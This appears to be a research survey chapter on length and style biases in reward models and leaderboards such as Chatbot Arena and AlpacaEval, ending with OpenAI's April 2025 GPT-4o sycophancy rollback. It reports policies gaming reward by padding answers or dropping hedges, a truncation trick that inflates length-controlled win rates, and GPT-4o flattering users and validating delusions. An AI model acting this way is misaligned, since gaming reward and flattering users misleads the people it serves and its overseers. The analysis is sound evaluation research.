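Ordinary votes reflect both the raters' taste and the quality of the answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that the answers preferred by visitors to the voting website Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words, while the rejected answers averaged 160. When GPT-4 was the judge, on a benchmark of general instructions called AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. They were closer, at 198 and 175, on another data set, where GPT-4 graded truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following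 separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate grades kept the judge focused on content. But the prompts and answers also differed between these data sets, and word counts don't measure how much of the extra length was useful.

A reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality when the two are correlated. Suppose that among ordinary answers, a hundred extra words add 0.3 to the true score on average, because they usually contain more information, and that raters add another 0.2 because they prefer longer answers. A network that could judge the information directly would add only 0.2 per hundred words for length itself, while one that couldn't judge it at all would do best by adding up to 0.5. The loss doesn't penalise the extra 0.3 on ordinary answers, because it is right on average. But it is an error when the hundred words are padding, so training a policy on these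 scores encourages padding.

A length preference can arise even without raters. Some developers build pairs by taking the winning answer from a strong model and the losing answer from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two are drawn independently, the best-fitting score for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one. If the strong model writes long answers 60% of the time and the weak model 40%, and nothing else about an answer indicates which model wrote it, a long answer scores 0.81 higher than a short one.

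*A Long Way to Go* (2024), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, was an early study of this problem. According to *Patterning in Practice*, it found that the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference data sets, and that reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, reports that this reproduced most of the improvements from the reward models of the time. The result may reflect the evaluation as much as the reward models, because a judge who likes long answers would record an improvement even if only length had changed.

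Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model, using formatting instead of length. They removed every pair containing lists from a preference data set, then added pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same text without it. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These results show that a large data set doesn't protect against a bias if few of its pairs bear on the feature. They don't show that a small bias in the labels grows into a large one, because the list won in every remaining pair that had one.

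### Matched pairs that differ in length

An experimenter can separate length from quality by lengthening an answer without improving it and seeing which version the reward model prefers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to lengthen each answer while changing nothing else, and finally to shorten the longer version again. They compared the lengthened answer with the re-shortened one rather than the original, so that both versions contained any traces GPT-4o leaves when it rewrites a text.

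Three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases, while four reward models trained on a public preference data set preferred it in 60.1% on average. With about a hundred pairs, chance can't explain a difference of that size. Three commercial models used as judges also differed from human preferences on length.

The human preference is less firm than the percentage suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among raters for length, excluding ties and three-way splits and counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. This implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. A majority vote of three also exaggerates individual raters' preferences, as it does with larger panels. If each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time. The reward models still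 differ clearly from that individual rate, but by 21 points instead of 26.

The matching is also imperfect. In the published example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, while the long one recommends aerobic exercise such as jogging for at least 30 minutes a day. A reader might reasonably value that detail, so some of the models' preference for longer versions may be a preference for their content.

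Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The opposite signs seem more important, because they mean the models tended to reward what people mildly disliked. The models were closest to people on list formatting and furthest from them on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

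They then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers was a list, human labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The correlation between length and human labels was about the same as in the matched pairs, so the models' preference for length probably didn't come from a simple preference for longer answers in the labels. It is more likely that the models used length as a substitute for quality, although the language models they were built from may also have contributed.

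Matched pairs can also be used for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer in 1,000 training pairs, kept the original preference labels, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' preference for longer versions fell by 15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 30. Their rate of disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 18 to a rise of 11, so it is unclear whether their judgements of length improved. Because the added words were always in the rejected answer, this training teaches a model to penalise length rather than ignore it. The same method slightly increased disagreement with people on list formatting and on agreeing with the user, where the models had been no more biased than people, but those increases could also be due to chance.

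### Subtracting length from the scores

Retraining is expensive, so many developers instead correct the scores of a finished reward model. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per character, commonly 0.001 points, or one point per thousand characters. This is like subtracting a known bonus, as described earlier, except that nobody has measured the bonus. The range of scores also varies between reward models, so a penalty that is negligible for a model whose scores span forty points can be far too large for one whose scores span two.

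Huang and colleagues estimate the bonus from the scores themselves. They write each score as a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

$$r = r^* + b(\text{length})$$

The method plots the scores of a large batch of answers against their lengths and fits a smooth curve by locally weighted regression, which fits a short straight line around each length and gives nearby points more weight. It takes the curve's height at each answer's length as $b$ and subtracts it from the answer's score. It needs no new labels or training, and it processes 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. Individual models ranged from a gain of 9.2 points to a loss of 1.0.

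The subtraction is valid only if longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. In the example above, the model's scores rise by 0.5 per hundred words, of which 0.3 is a real average difference in quality and 0.2 is the raters' preference for length. The method subtracts the full 0.5. This is right for padded answers, but for ordinary ones it also removes the real difference in quality, and the scores alone can't show which kind the batch contains.

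### Changing the network or its training pairs

Another approach is to find the neurons in the reward model that respond to length and suppress them. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five features of an answer: its length, its number of paragraphs, exclamation marks or bold phrases, and its overlap with the prompt. They used 500 benchmark examples to find these neurons and calculate each one's median activity. When the model scores a new answer, they set these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their medians. They do this to estimate how two answers would score if they were alike in all five features.

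A developer can also correct the training data by reweighting pairs. If the longer answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons between equally good answers, giving those 60 pairs a weight of two-thirds leaves a weighted count of 40 against 40, and the fitted advantage falls from 0.41 to zero. Real pairs aren't labelled as equally good, so a developer needs another way to choose the weights. *Patterning in Practice* uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard part.

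The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on each part. It then computes the weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and trains a new model with them. A finer version sets separate targets for subjects such as chat, code and mathematics. The table compares these corrections on RM-Bench. Shinoda and colleagues report the upper four rows for FsfairX, an open reward model, and the lower three come from *Patterning in Practice*.

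| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| With length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| With local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| With neurons set to medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| With reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
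| With reweighted pairs, finer targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

A model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. The uncorrected models score 39 and 45 points higher on Easy than on Hard. Reweighting reduces the 45-point gap to 17, and the length penalty reduces the 39-point gap to 23. Local regression reverses the gap, so the model scores 20 points higher on Hard, where the better answer is the plainer one, than on Easy.

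None of the corrections changes accuracy on the Normal part much. They alter how much style counts but don't make the reward model better at judging content. Losses on Easy offset most of the gains on Hard, so whether a correction is worthwhile depends on which kind of pair the model will be used to judge.

Shinoda and colleagues present their method as avoiding this trade-off. For FsfairX, it does so mainly by changing very little. For a smaller reward model, the method raised the Hard score by 2 points and lowered the Easy score by half a point. They also used the corrected reward models to choose training examples for a language model. With FsfairX, the language model's answers averaged 2,345 characters, compared with 2,368 without the correction and 1,881 with the length penalty. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose slightly, but the gain didn't come from shorter answers.

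One advantage of reweighting is that each weight belongs to a training pair that a person can read. The first version did badly on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Patterning in Practice* traces this to a small class of training pairs and confirms it by removing them. The same weights also worked for a smaller and a larger model of the same family. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that was not used to set the target, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the simple target and by 4.3 with the finer one.

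The constant $c$ from the derivation probably helps explain why local regression overshoots. Suppose a reward model has no length preference but adds 2 points to every answer to an essay prompt and none to answers to factual questions. Essays are longer, so a curve drawn through all the scores rises with length. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer of two answers to the same prompt, even though its length had not raised its score.

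*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this correction on five reward models and found a similar pattern. On AlpacaEval prompts, local regression reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when all answers were pooled. But when a developer picks the best of several answers to a prompt, only the correlation among those answers matters. After the correction, that correlation was negative for the four most recent models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before.

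### Reward models that penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the length preference by selecting their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this worked on five reward models. It used school mathematics problems because their answers can be lengthened without becoming wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer and a padded correct answer, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. The reward model had to choose between the incorrect answer and one of the correct ones. If length doesn't affect its choice, it should be right equally often with the concise and the padded version.

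The oldest of the five was no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues don't require a reward model to be indifferent to padding, which users may well dislike, but they argue that verbosity shouldn't outweigh correctness.

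A length penalty would make this fault worse, since it assumes that the model likes length. Fein and colleagues use a correction that works in either direction. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$, just before it computes the score. They average these lists over the padded correct answers and over the concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction $d$ that separates long answers from short ones. They then remove the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

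$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

The score can no longer depend on the answer's position along $d$, whether the model had rewarded or penalised that position. In tests, the correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers. For the oldest model, it reduced the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points.

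The correction works only to the extent that a single direction captures the bias, and it did not work for agreement with the user. When users suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred agreement 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they judged correctly without the suggestion. Removing the direction associated with agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

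Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models give hedged answers lower scores. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Hedging adds words, so a correction for length can also affect how confident the answers sound.

### A bias that moves to another feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* examines this possibility by training a policy, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using scores from a recent open reward model. The experiment subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every hundred tokens (word fragments) and compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each value.

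| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. The runs without a penalty matched the original model on confidence and factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline rather than the training itself.

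*Reward Bias Substitution* explains the result as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. The policy can no longer raise its reward by writing more, so it drops its hedges, which saves tokens and also raises the reward model's score. This fits the finding about hedging, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may leave less room to recall relevant facts before committing to an answer, and the 15-point drop in accuracy is large compared with the 0.04 rise in stated confidence. The experiment also used only one policy and one reward model.

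Removing a real bias can make a policy worse if that bias was offsetting another. Suppose a policy can give a hedged correct answer or a confident wrong one. The correct answer has a true lead of 0.5 and gets a length bonus of 0.4 because it is 200 words longer. The confident answer gets a bonus of 0.7 for its tone, so the correct answer leads by $0.5 + 0.4 - 0.7 = 0.2$. If a developer removes the length bonus exactly, the confident answer leads by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting policy that gives the confident answer 10% of the time, the ideal policy gives it 1.5% of the time before the correction and 45% afterwards.

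Another starting policy might never give confident wrong answers but often pad its correct ones, in which case the same correction would only remove the padding. The corrected reward model would score the same in both cases on a benchmark with a fixed set of answers, because those answers don't depend on the starting policy.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting policies that share the same reward model, correction, true scores and test set. After training with the corrected reward, one policy improves without any other bias growing, and another improves while a different bias changes. A third gets worse as its bias moves to another feature, and the fourth gets worse without such a move. Every measure computed on the fixed test set is identical in all four cases, even if the test set includes the true score of every answer. The proof doesn't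 show that such cases are common, so a good benchmark score may still be useful evidence in practice.

A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing what the policy writes after training with the original reward and after training with the corrected one. The developer has to measure the changes in true quality and in every other unwanted feature. The theorem is close to a definition, because these changes are what distinguish the outcomes, and true quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate. In practice, it is useful as a list of what to report. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports everything on the list. Twelve show that their policies improved but don't report what happened to the other features.

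The list of features also has to include the one the bias moves to. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends including at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophancy as well as confidence. In the training experiment, however, the measured rate of sycophancy did not change significantly.

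## Votes on Chatbot Arena and the adjustment for style

A preference for longer answers also affects public rankings of language models. The best-known ranking based on people's votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Its operators published first as LMSYS and then as LMArena, and the site is now called Arena.

A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and votes cast after the names are revealed don't count. Voters therefore can't favour a familiar name, but they can see how long each answer is and how it is formatted.

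### From votes to scores

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. The log-odds that model A wins a vote against model B equal $\beta_A - \beta_B$, and the fit picks the scores that minimise the same loss developers use for reward models. Multiplying the scores by about 174 puts them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Votes determine only the differences between scores, so the site has to fix one model's score. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for example, holds an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) adds that since July 2025 the fit has given less weight to battles that occur often, so that heavily tested models don't dominate it.

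On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points, so it should win about 51% of votes against the runner-up.

Voters see a model's writing habits every time they judge its answers. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one habitually writes longer ones, and voters' preference for length adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. That model wins 56% of the votes between them and is rated 43 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is about ±7 points after ten thousand votes and less than ±1 point after a million. More votes make the estimate of the lead more precise but don't show how much of the lead comes from length.

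### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates the effect of style from the votes and removes it from the scores. For each vote, it compares the two answers on four features: their length in tokens, and their numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. These differences enter the regression beside the models:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

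Each $z$ is the difference in one feature, and its coefficient $\gamma$ is the change in log-odds per unit of that difference. The regression estimates the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s together, but the controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$s, so it predicts how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features. Nobody has to know the bonus for length in advance because the regression estimates it, and the estimate is in log-odds, which avoids the problem of units described earlier.

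The method measures each difference relative to the total:

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the feature's values in the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. The normalisation puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable. LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features and with some of them left out.

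| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in length wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The same lead in lists wins only 51%. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer and the regression attributes the effect of the extra length to the lists.

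The next table shows how the controls changed the overall ranks of some models of the time.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

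Some of these changes look larger than they are because five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest loss of points could drop one of them several places. On a separate list of hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

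### Emoji, tone and the current leaderboard

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted the answers by tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, so emoji had almost no effect after controlling for the other features. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

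Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That may be partly because strong models, whose answers would win in any tone, write more cheerfully. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask the model to make fun of them. Arena concludes that voters prefer emotional answers, whether positive or negative, to neutral ones, but neutral answers beat those that are negative but not very negative 64% of the time. A single coefficient can't describe the effect of an insult both in conversations where the user asked for it and in those where it is a fault.

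Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The controlled version appears to be the default for text. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard, explaining that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that other leaderboards used the control.

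Emoji and tone probably aren't part of the default fit. LMArena said it would soon add them to every category, but a data set it released later in 2025 lists only token and formatting counts for style control. LMArena also reported with that release that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable.

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression. The site had started to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons, and in these chats voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. This second preference is less clearly a bias than the first. LMArena had already found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped less on follow-up questions when the previous reply came from another Gemini model. If models are better at continuing text from related models, the new term removes some real quality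 from their scores.

### AlpacaEval and SEAL Showdown

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar adjustment to an AI judge. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline model's. The regression has one term each for the model, the difference in length, and how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. The length term levels off as the difference grows, on the assumption that each extra word matters less than the one before. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the regression predicts for the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

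The adjustment was tested by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, the win rate of a GPT-4 preview ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Some of the remaining difference may reflect answer quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement is modest ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking included the voters' own preference for longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge was more biased toward longer answers than the voters were, and the corrected win rates may still contain some of that bias.

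Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that collects votes inside a chat application. During a conversation, the application occasionally shows the current model's answer beside another model's. The regression controls for differences in length, formatting and loading time, and for which model the user was already talking to. It measures the length difference in tokens, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one.

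Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but with all three controls it stayed ninth.

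Voters also tended to favour the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that voters may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, or that something the regression doesn't measure could be responsible. Models with extended thinking, which work through a problem before they answer, are slower, and they beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. Loading time may therefore be a proxy for answer quality, and controlling for it may hide some of the benefit of thinking.

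### When strength and style can't be separated

Suppose model L always writes long answers, model S always writes short ones, and L wins 60% of the votes between them. Let $z$ be 1 when a long answer meets a short one. Every vote then has the same $z$, so the regression has only one equation for two unknowns:

$$(\beta_L - \beta_S) + \gamma = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.4$$

| Bonus for a long answer, $\gamma$ | L's lead in strength, $\beta_L - \beta_S$ | Better model after the adjustment |
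|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | L |
| 0.4 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | S |

All three rows predict that L wins 60% of the votes, so they fit equally well, even with ten million votes. A fitting program may still return a single answer if it penalises large coefficients. With a small, equal penalty on the square of each coefficient, it assigns a third of the gap to style and two-thirds to strength. If it penalises only the style coefficient, it assigns the whole gap to strength. The penalty determines the split, and the votes provide no evidence for choosing one penalty over the other.

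Adding more models with fixed habits hardly helps. If three models always write 100, 200 and 400 tokens, LMSYS's ratio (the difference in length divided by the sum) is 1/3 for each neighbouring pair and 3/5 for the outer pair. The two neighbouring ratios add up to 1/15 more than the outer one, whereas gaps in strength add up exactly. The regression could in theory use this discrepancy to estimate $\gamma$, but any mismatch in the three measured log-odds would be fifteen times as large in the estimate. The estimate would also depend on voters' taste following this exact formula.

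A model whose style varies helps much more. Suppose model V writes short answers to some prompts and long answers to others. Against S, it wins 50% of votes with its short answers and 60% with its long ones. The regression attributes the difference to length and estimates $\gamma$ at 0.4. If the same bonus applies to every model, L's lead over S comes entirely from style.

This estimate is right only if V's long answers are no better than its short ones. V might write more when there is more useful information to include, making its long answers better by 0.2. The true bonus for length is then 0.2 and L is better than S by 0.2, but the votes are the same as before, so the adjustment again produces a tie. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of a reasoning question where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

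AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, so V's votes would not help to place L. Separate coefficients also let a developer exploit the link between length and quality within one model's answers. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the resulting data the short answers were also the bad ones, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. Length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the rate without length control.

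Another method computes separate win rates for comparisons where a model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then averages the two. This average becomes unstable when the model's answers are nearly always longer, because the other group contains few comparisons. The truncation trick gained 40.8 percentage points under this method.

The regression also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured. If confident answers win more votes and aren't systematically longer or more heavily formatted, a model that always sounds confident keeps its whole advantage. If confident answers are usually longer, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of confidence, as the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length when LMSYS left out length.

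### Taste or error

Whether to remove the effect of style depends on what the score is meant to measure. A preference for headings and detail is part of the score if the aim is to measure how much visitors like an answer, but it is a bias if the aim is to measure how correct or capable the model is. The votes are identical in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of the effect would not settle the choice.

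There are good reasons to count style. LMSYS observes that people care about how a model answers as well as what it says. Headings can make a long answer easier to search, and extra detail can save the user a second question. Someone choosing an assistant also gets the model's usual habits, so a prediction of how it would do if its answers were a different length may not be relevant to them.

Dubois and colleagues defend the adjustment by pointing out that a short instruction can change how long a model's answers are. They argue that people usually read a leaderboard as a comparison of models and don't expect the result to depend on the prompt. This is a better reason to discount length if users actually give such instructions, because those who keep the default settings get the model's default style along with its content.

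Some preferences are hard to defend. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of different qualities, including accuracy, instead of one overall verdict. This considerably improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. Readers who overlook an error might reject it if they noticed it, so their votes are weak evidence of what they value.

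But people don't always prefer length for its own sake. Most raters preferred the longer version in only about a third of Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs. These raters were not Arena's voters, but the result suggests that some of the positive length coefficient on Arena reflects extra content. If so, style control removes too much.

Questions with known answers can be used to test whether preferences track correctness. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and general facts. They compared a ranking by accuracy with a Bradley–Terry ranking from pairwise verdicts by five AI judges. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on only half, was above 0.79 throughout. On four of the five benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry ranking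 put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order.

Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference to these rankings. But style did matter in the 60% of comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong. In those cases, judges relied on superficial cues. The chance that they preferred a given answer was either 81% or 29%, depending on whether there was repetitive text. This effect disappeared when only one answer was correct.

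Yet a ranking based only on these uninformative pairs had a tau of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. More accurate models evidently also tended to write answers that looked better to the judges, so removing every effect of appearance could discard evidence about accuracy. However, the judges in this study were language models, and every question had a checkable answer. Human voters on Arena may rely more on appearance, particularly for open-ended prompts with no single correct answer.

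LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting as a next step. Showing voters a randomly chosen short or long version of the same model's answer would remove the correlation between a model's strength and the length of its answers. If the versions also had the same content, the votes would show how much length alone affects voters' preferences. Whether the ranking should include that effect would still depend on the ranking's purpose.

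## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers, but users of a chat assistant usually see one at a time and can rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to its training. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

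### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had started to praise virtually any idea uncritically, and that users described it supporting delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

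In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer post of 2 May is more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs data, changes to memory (what the model retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

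ChatGPT's memory feature is also a plausible cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph user profile before messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show what happened in ChatGPT.

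OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other things, so a bias in those ratings could have improved the test results as well as distorting the training.

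### A thumb as a threshold

We can model a thumb in the same way as the earlier acceptability labels, with a bonus $b$ for answers that agree with the user. With a true score $s$ and a threshold $t$ as before, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = s + b - t$$

Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief. An answer that corrects it has a true score of 1.0, while an answer that agrees with it has a true score of 0.4 but gets a bonus of 1.0 for agreeing. If the threshold is 0, the correcting answer gets a thumbs-up in 73% of votes and the agreeing answer in 80%. More votes would only confirm the agreeing answer's lead of 0.4 in log-odds, even though its true score is 0.6 lower.

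Most users never vote, which can add another bias. Let $v_+$ be the chance that a satisfied user votes and $v_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Among the votes cast, the log-odds become

$$\log\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = s + b - t + \log\frac{v_+}{v_-}$$

If neither chance varies from answer to answer, the last term shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount. For example, if satisfied users vote 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%, the approval rates rise to 84% and 89%, but the gap in log-odds is still 0.4.

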